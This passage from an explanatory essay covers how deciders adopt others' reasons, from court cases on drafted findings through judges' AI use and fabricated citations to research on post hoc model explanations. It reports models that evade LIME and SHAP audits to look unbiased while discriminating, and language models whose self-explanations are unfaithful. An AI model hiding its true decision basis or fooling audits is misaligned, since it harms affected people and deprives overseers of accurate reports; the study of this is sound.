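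Russia appealed to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2021). An independent adviser to the court, Vlas (2021), recommended rejecting the whole appeal. The court rejected the complaint about Valasek without giving reasons, as a rule allows when a complaint raises no question important for the development of the law. But it set aside the 2020 judgment because of a separate argument, that the shareholders had committed fraud in the arbitration, and sent the case to the appeals court in Amsterdam.

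The Amsterdam court held in 2024 that Russia had raised the fraud too late. On 17 October 2025 the Supreme Court dismissed Russia's last appeal, so the awards stand (Wilts, 2025, *Dutch Supreme Court maintains Yukos awards in final ruling*). AP (2025) reports that the court called this "a definitive end" to the dispute. No Dutch court decided how much of the awards Valasek wrote.

### A lawyer who helps a tribunal write

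Members of a tribunal may need more help than judges or professional arbitrators. In Khan v. College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario (1992), a doctor challenged a disciplinary committee's finding of professional misconduct. The committee consisted of doctors and lay people, and its legal adviser had helped prepare its written reasons. The adviser was not the lawyer who had prosecuted the doctor.

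The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the finding. It thought courts should not expect every tribunal to write its reasons as a judge would, and that the help a tribunal may have depends on its membership, workload, the law that created it and the kind of case. But the decision and the reasons must remain the committee's, and the help must not compromise the fairness or integrity of the proceedings.

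The test is harder to satisfy for points of law than for the facts. A doctor on the committee can judge whether a colleague behaved properly, but may be unable to judge whether a paragraph about the admissibility of evidence is right. If the adviser writes that paragraph, the members can approve it only by trusting him. When he writes about the facts, he is putting into words what the members concluded from the witnesses they heard.

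### What a court may ask the decider

The Morgan cases were about the commissions that livestock dealers charged at the Kansas City stockyards. The US Secretary of Agriculture could set maximum rates after a full hearing. The dealers alleged that he had signed an order without hearing or reading the evidence and arguments. In Morgan v. United States (1936), the Supreme Court held that such an order would be invalid, because "the one who decides must hear". The Court allowed an examiner to take the evidence and staff to sift and analyse it, as long as the Secretary then considered it himself.

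The case returned to the Court in 1938, after the Secretary, Henry Wallace, had testified about how he reached his decision. The officials who argued the government's side had also prepared the findings and discussed them with him in private. He largely accepted them, and the dealers had no chance to see them beforehand or respond. The Court struck down the order. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes compared Wallace to a judge who lets the plaintiff's lawyer write the findings, discusses them with that lawyer privately and adopts them without showing them to the defendant. Almost half a century later, Bessemer City did get a chance to respond, and filed its 12 pages of objections.

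In 1941 the Court considered whether the dealers should have been allowed to question Wallace. They had asked him in detail how he studied the record and consulted his subordinates. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that Wallace should never have had to answer, because a court may not probe a Secretary's mental processes any more than a judge's.

The Morgan cases therefore require the decider to consider the evidence but usually stop anyone from asking whether he did. This saves officials from spending time defending old decisions under oath and lets them speak freely to their staff. It also means a Secretary who signs an order unread will usually get away with it if the procedure looks proper.

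Courts allow an exception when there is strong evidence of bad faith. In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department wanted the answers to help enforce voting rights. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question since soon after taking office and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court concluded that the stated reason was contrived and sent the matter back to him. The challengers proved this with emails and other records, which parties almost never get from a judge's chambers.

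### Reasons given afterwards

Sometimes everyone can see that a reason is new. In SEC v. Chenery (1943), the managers of a utility company had bought its preferred shares during a reorganisation. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the sale of shares, refused to let them exchange those shares for shares in the new company on the same terms as other shareholders, because it thought earlier court decisions on managers' duties required it to refuse.

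The Supreme Court read those decisions differently. The commission's lawyers then argued that its own experience with reorganisations justified the refusal. The Court replied that this might be a good reason, but the commission had not relied on it, and a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency itself gave. The Court sent the case back, and the commission refused the managers again, this time citing its experience. The Court upheld the new order in 1947.

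Appeals courts have more freedom to supply a new reason when they review a judge's decision. If a trial judge rules for a tenant because an eviction notice was late, Judge Moreno's court can affirm on the ground that nobody signed the notice. The Court explained the difference in Chenery. An appeals court has authority to decide the legal question itself, so sending the case back would waste time. But Congress had given the choice of policy to the commission, so a court or lawyer who supplied the policy reason would be making that choice without the authority to do so.

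That explanation doesn't cover a later reason from someone who does have the authority. Such a reason was at issue in Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California (2020). The case concerned a programme that gave roughly 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children protection from deportation and permission to work. In September 2017 the acting head of the department, Elaine Duke, ended the programme because the Attorney General considered it unlawful. A federal judge found her explanation inadequate and gave the department time to improve it. Her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, stood by Duke's decision in a June 2018 memorandum and added policy reasons.

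The Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to consider the added reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Nielsen could have made a new decision, which courts would have judged on her own reasons. Since she chose to defend Duke's decision instead, she could explain Duke's reasons more fully but not add others. The decision failed on Duke's reasons because she had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the other benefits, or how much people had come to rely on the programme.

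Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that the rule against later reasons was meant for lawyers' arguments in court. Nielsen was the official in charge and had signed her explanation. Roberts answered that the problem was "the timing, not the speaker".

Kavanaugh has a good point if the only question is whether Nielsen had adopted the reasons, since she presumably understood them, could have rejected them and was willing to answer for them. But the reasons Nielsen gave in 2018 can't have influenced Duke's decision in 2017. The majority also wanted officials to be accountable for the reasons they gave the public, and didn't want challengers to face a new explanation each time they answered the last one.

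Courts enforce this rule by comparing dates on official documents, so it doesn't cover what happens before an agency acts. An agency head may choose a result on Monday, ask her lawyers to find a justification, and sign their memorandum on Friday. The decision and the reasons are then both officially dated Friday, which satisfies the rule. Judge Moreno's opinion about the missing signature would satisfy it in the same way, although she had voted because the notice was late.

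An agency can also issue a new decision that gives its new reasons and reaches the same result, as the commission did in Chenery. A sceptic might call this a formality, but the official has to decide again with the new reasons in front of her, and she may find that they support a different result.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who wrote the text | When, and for whom | How the court tested it | Result |
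|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson | The winner's lawyers | After the judge announced the result, at his request | His own outline, the loser's chance to object, and his changes | Findings stood |
| Cojocaru | The winners' lawyers | Before the decision, as argument for their clients | Whether the loser had strong evidence that he had not thought independently | Copying excused, most claims failed on other grounds |
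| Yukos | Allegedly the tribunal's assistant | Before the award, for the arbitrators | Whether Russia could show that he had made decisions or that nobody checked his drafts | Awards stood |
| Khan | The committee, with its legal adviser | Before the reasons were final, for the committee | Whether the reasons were still the committee's and the process fair | Finding stood |
| Morgan (1938) | Officials who had argued one side | Before the order, for the Secretary | Whether the other side could see and answer their claims | Order struck down |
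| Chenery | The agency's lawyers | After the order, for the court | Whether the agency had given the reason when it acted | Sent back |
| Regents | A later head of the department | After the decision, for the court | Whether the reason was in the original explanation | Sent back |

None of these courts rejected reasons simply because the decider hadn't written them. Surprisingly, they also accepted drafts from people with an obvious interest in the result, such as Anderson's lawyers, who were writing for a client, unlike the assistant in Yukos.

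But an opponent can check an interested party's draft. Bessemer City had the knowledge and the motive to find mistakes in what Anderson's lawyers wrote, and the judge received its objections before he issued his findings. The stockyard dealers could have objected too if anyone had shown them the officials' draft. Nobody outside the tribunal saw Valasek's drafts, and landlords in Moreno's court never see her clerk's drafts.

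The Canadian judges could also compare the trial judgment with the plaintiffs' submissions to see what the trial judge had changed, which an appeals court can't do with a clerk's draft.

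## AI-drafted text in judges' chambers

A law clerk can now ask an AI program for a first draft, and a judge can ask for one without involving a clerk. A judge who signs an AI draft still has to adopt its reasons as her own, so she is in much the same position as Judge Moreno was with her clerk's draft. But these programs sometimes cite cases that don't exist, and in 2025 two federal judges issued rulings containing material that AI had invented.

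### How many judges use AI

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 502 federal judges, randomly sampled from the 1,738 the researchers had identified, of whom 112 replied. Linna believes it is the first study of federal judges' use of AI to have a random sample, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). Of the judges who replied, 61.6 per cent had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4 per cent did so weekly or daily. The most widely used tools were the AI features of Westlaw, a legal database (38.4 per cent), followed by ChatGPT (28.6 per cent).

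Judges mainly used AI for legal research (30 per cent) and for reviewing documents (15.5 per cent). Only 1.8 per cent (two judges out of 110) used it to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases, and 2.7 per cent used it to edit them. Even if the judges who replied are typical, the sample is so small that the number of judges who used AI for drafting, among all 1,738, could be as low as four or as high as about 110.

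The judges who replied may also not be typical. LawNext, a legal news site, gives the survey's margin of error as about 9 percentage points, but that figure doesn't account for which judges chose to answer. Judges with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply, and a judge who uses it to write opinions has some reason to keep quiet. Only six appeals judges replied, a response rate of 11.8 per cent, compared with 33.7 per cent among bankruptcy judges. We can therefore learn very little from the survey about the appeals courts, where clerks' drafting has caused much of the controversy.

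The answers also depended on what the judges were asked. When Jaitley and colleagues asked about particular tasks, 51 per cent of judges said they didn't use AI in their work. Fifteen of these judges had just reported using one of the listed tools, including three who used one every week. Perhaps they didn't think of a feature in a familiar database as AI.

Judges reported somewhat more use by their clerks and other staff, including 39.8 per cent for legal research, but not all of them know what their staff do. "I am not certain whether they use any type of AI", one wrote. Another judge's clerk finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI program to write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases in the program's memo were fake.

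About a third of the judges permitted AI in their chambers (25.9 per cent) or both permitted and encouraged it (7.4 per cent). Another 20.4 per cent formally prohibited it, 17.6 per cent discouraged it, and 24.1 per cent had no official policy. The judges' comments show that these categories overlap. One judge who encouraged AI had a firm policy against using it to write orders or opinions, while one who prohibited it let clerks use Westlaw's AI for research. A third permitted AI for research but not for reasoning or writing, explaining that "we make the decision. We write the opinions." The "we" seems to include the clerks, which would mean that this judge lets clerks help with the writing but doesn't let them use AI for it.

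*Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025), a set of guidelines for American judges, likewise covers both judges and the people who work with them. Drafting with AI has probably become more common since the survey. *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (Bloomberg Law, March 2026) reported that federal judges were increasingly trying AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings.

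### Judge Wingate's restraining order

In June 2025 a group of teachers, professors, students, parents and organisations challenged a new Mississippi law, House Bill 1193. Among other things, it bars public schools and universities from requiring diversity training. On 20 July Henry Wingate, a federal trial judge in Mississippi since 1985, issued a temporary restraining order, which briefly blocks a law while the court considers a longer-lasting order.

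Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, describes the errors an appeals court later found in the order. The order listed 11 people and organisations as plaintiffs although they had never been parties, and two officials as defendants although nobody had sued them in those roles. It attributed four phrases to the law, including "critical race theory", that the law doesn't contain. It also cited written statements from four people who were not in the record and, in the appeals court's words, "may not even exist".

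The false plaintiffs included the Mississippi Library Association and the Black Student Union at Jackson State University, according to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026). Groups like these might well have joined such a lawsuit, so the list would have looked plausible to anyone who didn't compare it with the complaint.

The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. The court then took the order off the public docket and replaced it, without explanation, with a corrected version also dated 20 July. When the state asked the court to restore the original to the record, the court refused and called the errors "clerical". The appeals judges could read the original only because the state had attached a copy to a later filing.

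In October 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Wingate asking whether AI had played a part. Wingate replied through the courts' administrative office that a clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search program that writes answers to questions, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant". He said an early draft had reached the docket without his chambers' usual review because of "a lapse in human oversight".

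By then Wingate had also issued a preliminary injunction, which normally blocks a law until the case is over. On 22 October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the Fifth Circuit appeals court vacated the injunction and ordered the chief judge of Wingate's court to give the case to another judge. The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional and imposed no sanction on Wingate.

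Judge Jerry Smith, who wrote the opinion, called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least". He found that even the corrected restraining order cited a case that doesn't exist, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. The news outlet Mississippi Today had questioned that citation in July 2025, more than a year earlier. Smith also thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents, an error a judge can make without AI, so we can't tell whether Wingate would have lost the case over the fabrications alone.

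A second judge joined Smith's opinion. The third, Catharina Haynes, joined only its last paragraph, which vacated the injunction and reassigned the case. So all three judges agreed on the judgment, but only two adopted the reasons for it.

At oral argument, one of the appeals judges had asked whether the panel could be confident that the invented citations had not swayed Wingate's decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. If Wingate had already decided to block the law when the clerk opened Perplexity, the program affected only the explanation. But the order also claimed, without evidence, that three universities had cancelled diversity programmes because of the law. Courts grant urgent orders partly to prevent harm, so this claim might have changed the decision of a judge who believed it.

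Smith wrote sarcastically that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law to serve a policy agenda. But the appeals court couldn't in fact tell from the orders which of the reasoning was Wingate's, and it had only his own account of how the errors arose.

### Where adoption failed

A similar failure occurred in New Jersey that summer. Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of CorMedix, a drug company, in an opinion with invented quotations and misstated outcomes of real cases. He withdrew it after the company's lawyer pointed out the errors. In a letter that Grassley published in October 2025, Neals wrote that a law student intern had used ChatGPT for research, without permission and against his chambers' policy. Like Wingate, he said the ruling had gone out before the usual review.

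If both letters are accurate, adoption failed at the first step, because neither judge had read the text closely enough to accept its reasons. That resembles Moreno's worst option, signing her clerk's draft without reading it. But Moreno's clerk would at least have understood and believed the argument. The clerk in Mississippi and the intern in New Jersey passed on material they hadn't checked, so the parties may have received some reasons that no person had considered.

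Wingate's corrected order is harder to excuse than his first one. The state had already told the court that the first order contained false statements, so whoever prepared the new version had good reason to look up every citation. Posting an early draft by mistake can't explain why the corrected order still cited a nonexistent case.

The two judges also differed in how they answered for their mistakes. Neals withdrew his opinion, which let readers know he no longer stood by it. Wingate replaced his with a new text under the old date and kept the original out of public view, which made it harder for anyone to ask him about it.

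Both judges then tightened their procedures. Neals put his ban on AI in writing, having previously told his staff about it only orally. Wingate wrote that a second clerk would check every draft before it reached him. A second clerk can catch a fake case, which would have prevented most of the embarrassment. But the clerk can't accept the reasons on the judge's behalf, so Wingate would still have to read the draft as closely as before.

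### What judges hand over

Re divides an appeals court's work into choosing a rule, choosing a result and writing an opinion. A judge can do each task without AI (independence), review a program's proposals or assessments (guidance), or let the program do the task (delegation). The table sorts some known uses by these tasks and approaches.

| | Independence | Guidance | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
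| Rule | A judge works out the rule from the precedents | A Florida magistrate judge used AI to research a question that arose during a hearing | No clear example |
| Result | A judge in the survey lets clerks research with AI but insists that "we make the decision" | 4.5 per cent of judges in the survey used AI to "inform decisions" | 1.8 per cent used AI to "make decisions" |
| Opinion | Chambers that forbid drafting with AI | Judges have AI draft procedural histories, then review them | Wingate's first order, to the extent that nobody checked what Perplexity wrote |

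The survey didn't define "make decisions", so the two judges who reported using AI for this may have meant decisions about matters such as scheduling, rather than about who wins. Re expects guidance on opinions to be the most important use of AI in courts in the near future, although most earlier writing on the subject was about programs that help choose results, for example in bail hearings.

His grid sorts uses by what the program does, but adoption also depends on what the judge can check. Colin Birss, an English appeals judge, said in 2023 that he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and put its paragraph into a judgment. He could tell that it was right because he had been about to write the same thing himself. A judge who asks for a summary of an unfamiliar area and pastes it in belongs in the same box of the grid, but has only trusted the program and has not adopted the text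 as Birss did.

A judge can also hand over more than she means to. Re points out that the categories affect one another, since the choice of a rule or result limits which opinions are possible. The choice of an opinion also limits which rules and results are possible. If Moreno typed "affirm" into a program in the leaflet case, the program would pick the rule as well as write the opinion, as her clerk could.

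### Machine-written reasons for unexplained rulings

Courts decide many appeals in one sentence, without giving reasons. Re imagines a court that still decides these cases as it does now, but has a program review the record and write a plausible explanation for each ruling. The losing party would at least get an explanation that someone without a lawyer could follow. But Re warns that it might be unrelated to the actual basis for the decision.

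This could happen even if the program made no mistakes. Suppose a tenant named Okafor appeals against her eviction for unpaid rent and argues that her heating was broken. Moreno's panel votes to affirm because Okafor never mentioned the heating at trial, and appeals courts usually refuse to consider new arguments. The program receives the briefs, the trial record and the word "affirmed", but no record of what the judges said to one another. It writes four clear paragraphs on why broken heating doesn't excuse a tenant from paying rent.

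Those paragraphs may state the law correctly, but Okafor now believes that three judges considered her argument and rejected it. If her next landlord also leaves her without heating, she may not bother to raise the argument at trial, which is what she should have learned to do. A program could have detected that she raised it too late, but with two good grounds in the file, it couldn't have determined which one the judges relied on, and they might not all have relied on the same one.

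A clerk whose only instruction is "affirm" has the same problem, but he can ask Moreno what she meant, and she will read his draft before she signs it. A court would want automatic explanations because they take up no judge's time. Having a judge read and correct each one would use up much of the time saved, but without that review nobody would have adopted the explanations as their own.

A court could reduce the risk by having a judge type in the ground for the decision, such as "not raised at trial", for the program to expand. That takes a few seconds and starts the explanation from a reason the judges really had. The program might still add arguments they never considered, so someone would have to tell it not to.

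Re also worries that if people can't distinguish a judge's real reasons from automatic ones, they may come to treat all judicial opinions as "cheap, fake AI talk". Courts could label the automatic explanations, but he cites a 2023 study in which people thought less of pro-vaccination messages when they knew AI had written them.

A court in the Chinese city of Shenzhen has used a language model, a program that generates text, to help write the reasons for its decisions. John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li, who had earlier studied how Chinese judges justify biased decisions, described the practice in a 2024 article. The judge decides the case, the model writes reasoning to support the decision, and the judge revises the text. This is better than Re's imagined system in one respect, because a judge reads the reasons and can reject them.

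But the model generates reasons for whatever result the judge has entered. Liu and Li suggest that this could strengthen a judge's first impression, including any bias or mistake in it. Their experiment with judges gave mixed evidence for this. The concern is still reasonable, given Liu's earlier experiments on deciding before writing and on delegating the reasons, since judges in Shenzhen do both.

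### Whether AI is just another clerk

One judge in the survey reported that a clerk treats AI "like an eager 1st year law grad". Many of the arguments for letting judges use AI rest on that comparison. If Moreno can adopt an argument that her clerk found, or one from a lawyer's brief, she can adopt one that a program produced, provided that she understands it, can reject it and will answer for it. Another judge wrote, "I really don't care about the source", and said that people could use AI, search on Google or call their cousin, as long as the arguments and citations were sound.

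This is right about what adoption requires, because none of the conditions depends on who or what wrote the draft. The source matters even less on the institutional view. The better objections are that a judge will find the conditions harder to meet when a program wrote the draft.

#### Invented facts

When a clerk cites a case, the citation is normally good evidence that the case exists and that he has looked at it, so Moreno can spend her time on whether his argument works. A citation from an AI program looks the same whether or not the case exists, so somebody has to look up every case. A judge who uses AI because she is short of time may not do this, and may assume that her clerk has.

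Programs that search a legal database can reduce the number of fake cases, because they have real ones to draw on. Jaitley and colleagues note that other errors, such as a wrong summary of a real case's holding, are harder to eliminate. These errors are also harder to notice, because Moreno or her clerk has to read the case to find them, whereas anyone can discover in a minute that *Cousins v. School Board* doesn't exist.

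Clerks make this kind of mistake too, and a good program may eventually make fewer than a tired clerk does. The objection would then be much weaker. However, judges would probably check drafts less often as the programs improved, so each remaining error could be more likely to end up in an opinion.

#### Answerability

One judge in the survey said that a clerk who cites an invented case can expect to be fired, and another wrote that a judge who published one would have to "give serious consideration to resigning". These consequences give people strong reasons to be careful. A program has no comparable stake in getting a citation right, because it can't lose a job or a reputation.

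This isn't a sufficient argument against adoption, though. The judge answers for a clerk's draft, as Judge Shadur did, and could do the same for a program's. But Moreno would lose a colleague she can question. If she asks her clerk whether he read the whole old precedent, he knows whether he did, and he would be embarrassed to be caught lying. A program will also produce an answer, but she has less reason to rely on it.

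The problem is worse when the clerk uses the program. Moreno may think she is reading his analysis and trust it for that reason. In both Mississippi and New Jersey, the judge received the program's text through a junior person, which may have made it seem safer than it was. A judge who wants a clerk's judgment therefore needs to know which parts of a draft the clerk wrote or checked himself.

#### Disagreement and diversity

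Re expects AI to remove some of the friction that makes judges think again. A clerk may have stubborn views, and even a deferential one takes a few days to write a draft, during which the judge may change her mind. Both checks weaken if she knows a program will carry out any instruction at once.

But a judge can also use a program to find arguments against her own view. Re thinks AI could improve decisions if judges asked it for the strongest arguments on each side before making up their minds. He imagines a rule that a program must write and circulate a dissent before the court decides. In the eviction case, such a dissent would very likely have mentioned the precedent that excuses short delays, and Moreno would have seen it before she voted. Re doubts that most judges will use AI this way voluntarily, since it is easier to decide quickly and use the program to justify the result.

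A biased program could also affect far more cases than a biased clerk. A clerk with a strong bias affects one judge for a year or two, and other chambers have clerks with other biases. Thousands of judges could use the same program, so a slight tilt in how it describes tenants' claims could affect cases all over the country. Re cites an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which people who wrote with the help of an opinionated program changed their own views. But a court can test a program on thousands of sample cases before anyone uses it, which it could never do with a clerk.

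#### The opinion that will not write

When a judge finds that an opinion "won't write", that can also be a warning that her result is wrong. Re thinks judges who use AI will sometimes get the same warning, for example when they see that even the program's best draft is weak. But he expects fewer warnings overall, because AI makes it easy to produce a plausible opinion for a weak position.

Moreno's clerk might struggle for two days to explain why a notice three days late is void despite the old precedent. The difficulty is a sign that something is wrong, and he may mention it to her. A program could take a few seconds to write a smooth paragraph distinguishing the precedent, and neither Moreno nor the clerk would have any reason to think the point was difficult.

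This is a prediction, since nobody seems to have compared judges who write with AI against judges who write alone or with clerks. A well-designed program might flag a contrary precedent more reliably than a nervous clerk would. Much would depend on what the judge asked it to do. Asking it to "write an opinion reversing because the notice was late" would encourage a draft that hides the difficulty. She might discover the difficulty if she first asked whether a notice three days late is void.

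Re suggests a rule that would bar judges from using powerful writing tools until they have worked through the arguments on both sides. Moreno would have to read the landlord's brief, and probably the precedent it relies on, before asking for a draft. The rule would be hard to enforce because nobody outside her chambers can see when she opened the program.

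## Explaining one model's decision with another model

When a judge uses AI to draft an opinion, a person still decides the case, but in other settings a model makes the decision. A bank's loan model, for example, may refuse an applicant by combining dozens of numbers in a way nobody at the bank can follow. The bank can use a second model as an explainer for the loan model, which is the decider. The explanation is post hoc, meaning that the explainer composes it after the decision, by a process that did not produce the decision.

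Judge Moreno and her clerk can discuss a draft. Whether two models can do anything similar depends on how the explainer works.

### Fitting a surrogate model

One kind of explainer is a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the decider. An analyst runs the loan model on many applications, records its decisions, and searches for a short set of rules that gives the same decisions. She can then read the rules as an explanation of what the loan model does.

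Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, describe a method that produces a list of rules, such as "if income is below $40,000, refuse; otherwise approve". The method looks for the list that makes this sum as small as possible:

disagreement + λ × K

Disagreement is the share of cases on which the surrogate and the decider differ, K is the number of rules, and λ is a penalty that the analyst sets for each rule. Without the penalty, the method could match almost every decision with a list too long for anyone to read. Researchers call the share of cases on which the two models agree the surrogate's fidelity:

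fidelity = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[c(xᵢ) = b(xᵢ)]

Here b is the decider, c is the surrogate and n is the number of cases. The bracket equals 1 if b and c agree on case xᵢ and 0 if they don't.

Suppose a loan model refuses everyone who lives in eight particular postcodes and approves everyone else. Most people in those postcodes have low incomes, so 1,000 applicants divide like this:

| | Income below $40,000 | Income of $40,000 or more |
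|---|---|---|
| The eight postcodes | 375 | 25 |
| All other postcodes | 25 | 575 |

The loan model refuses the 400 people in the first row. A surrogate whose only rule is about income refuses the 400 people in the first column. The two models agree on 375 refusals and 575 approvals, which is 950 of the 1,000 cases, so the surrogate's fidelity is 95 per cent.

A list naming all eight postcodes would agree with the loan model every time, but it would need eight rules. If λ is 0.01, that list scores 0.08 and the income rule scores 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06, so the method picks the income rule. If λ is 0.005, the list scores 0.04 and the income rule scores 0.055, so the method picks the list. Aïvodji and colleagues used both of these values in their experiments. Whether the applicants get the true explanation therefore depends on how much the analyst values a short one, even though nobody in this example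 is trying to mislead them.

### Agreement and faithfulness

A surrogate can have high fidelity without being faithful, because a faithful explanation must identify what actually produced the decision. Suppose Nadia earns $35,000, lives in one of the eight postcodes, and hears that the model refused her because of her income. She takes a second job and reapplies with an income of $45,000, but the model refuses her again. The explanation matched the decision on her first application, but it led her to change the wrong thing. The same would happen to all 375 people in her position.

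The 95 per cent figure can't show this because it comes from real applicants, among whom low incomes and the eight postcodes nearly always go together. To separate the two, the analyst has to change one and leave the other alone. If she raises Nadia's income on the form, the loan model still rejects the application, but if she changes the postcode instead, the model approves it. Many tests of faithfulness alter the input this way and check whether the decision changes as the explanation implies.

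The eviction case has the same structure. A late notice and an unsigned notice both lead to a win for this tenant. We would need a case with a late but signed notice to find out which defect Moreno cared about.

Some explainers, including the popular methods LIME and SHAP, explain one decision at a time by testing the decider on invented cases close to the real one. For Nadia, they would probably identify the postcode. But a determined company can get around them. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes earlier work in which models discriminated against real people while LIME and SHAP produced explanations that looked unbiased. The invented cases often combine features that real people don't have together, so a model can distinguish them and treat them fairly while discriminating against real applicants.

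### Asking a language model why

A language model can write an explanation in ordinary prose, which most applicants would prefer to a list of rules. Suppose the bank shows a language model Nadia's application, says that the loan model refused it, and asks why. The language model has no record of the loan model's computation. It will probably mention her income, because low income is a common reason for refusing a loan.

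Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of guess in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, using posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each case, the user had added an opinion and the model had agreed with it. The opinion had changed the model's answer in half of the cases, while in the rest the model would have given the same answer without it. The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, why the first model had answered as it did. Opus always cited the user's opinion, so it was wrong half the time.

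Opus did better on the narrower question of whether removing the opinion would have changed the answer. For answers by Alibaba's small open model Qwen3-8B, Opus answered yes in 67 per cent of the cases where the opinion had mattered and in 12 per cent of those where it hadn't. Explainers seem prone to name the most obvious influence when asked an open question, whether or not it made any difference.

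An explainer can test its guesses if it can experiment on the decider. Karvonen and colleagues built a system in which one model investigates another's odd behaviour by editing the prompt and collecting new answers. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B answered that the function call randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. The code names the function's two inputs "max" and "min", and the investigating model proposed these names as a possible cause. When it renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 answers instead of 26.

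An investigation like this involves 5 to 15 experiments and costs roughly one or two dollars. The investigating model's final explanation can still be incomplete or partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues based their tests only on the measured effects of the edits.

Karvonen and colleagues gave a predicting model three tools for interpreting the decider's activations, the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. The predictor had to judge whether a particular edit would change the decider's behaviour. Without any tool, it ranked a true claim above a false one about 81 per cent of the time, and none of the tools improved on this. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited words and the behaviour, but one tool's output contained an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that did change the behaviour.

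### Whether a model explains itself better

The bank could avoid an outside explainer by using a language model to make the decision and asking it for its reasons. This would help if the model had privileged access, an advantage over other models in explaining its own behaviour. Moreno has a similar advantage over her clerk, because she can remember thinking about the late notice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI, lists privileged access as one of the field's core hypotheses.

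The standard test comes from a 2024 study by Felix Binder and colleagues. Two models learn from the same records of how one of them behaves, then predict how it will behave in new cases. If that model predicts itself better than the other does, it is apparently using information that isn't in the records.

#### An advantage on three tasks

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept a deciding model fixed and trained a copy of it, along with other models, to explain it. They found the correct answers by experimenting on the decider directly. The copy had an advantage over the other models on three tasks.

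One task was to describe features, which are patterns of activation that respond to a particular kind of input, such as the names of cities. Another was to predict the effect of changing activations. For example, the researchers ran the decider on "Paris is the capital of" but replaced some of its activations with those from the same phrase about Rome. The explainer had to say whether the answer would change, and to what. In the last task, the decider answered multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: B" at the end, and the explainer had to say whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what.

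The table gives scores out of 100. For features, the decider was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and the outside model was Qwen3-8B. The two models swapped roles for the other tasks.

| Task | Decider, after training | Outside model, after training | Decider, without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a feature | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Predict the effect of changed activations | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
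| Predict the effect of removing a hint | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

In the last column, an outside model that had studied the decider did far better than the decider did without training. This matters to anyone who plans to ask a model for its reasons.

Li and colleagues also compared the decider with a more capable explainer, Llama-3.1-70B, which is almost nine times as large. The larger model's best score for describing features was 74.1, slightly below the decider's score for describing its own, though the two tied on a different measure. The larger model took part only in this task in the main experiments, so the evidence that a model can beat a stronger outsider covers fewer tasks than the evidence that it can beat one of similar size.

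Two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B did as well as the model itself. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version, scored 77.0, and a version with extra training in following instructions scored 77.1. Having similar activations seems to help the explainer, even if it is a different model. Llama-3.1-70B also improved, from 63.9 to 74.1, after the researchers trained a component to translate the decider's activations into the 70B model's format. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a similar finding from tests of models' judgements about language, where similarity between models explained most of the apparent advantage.

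#### Explanations as an aid to prediction

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations that models gave without special training. A model might decide whether a patient has heart disease, based on a short description, and explain its answer. Another model, the predictor, then guesses what the first one will decide about a slightly different patient. It guesses once without seeing the explanation and once after reading it. The score is

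(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent of the time with it, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent, which is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removed.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, and the models' own explanations scored between 11 and 37 per cent. For the best models from each of five families, they then replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. Scores fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The GPT-5 models' score fell most, from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent.

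The advantage appeared in all five families, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But it is small, since even for the GPT-5 models, the other models' explanations gave almost nine-tenths of the benefit. The other models seem to have explained their own answers, because the researchers matched them to the decider only by the answer. That is like replacing Moreno's opinion with one by another judge who voted the same way. A model that had studied the decider's past behaviour might have done better.

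A model's own explanation can also be badly wrong. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Depending on the model, about 5 to 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them.

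#### Two studies without a consistent advantage

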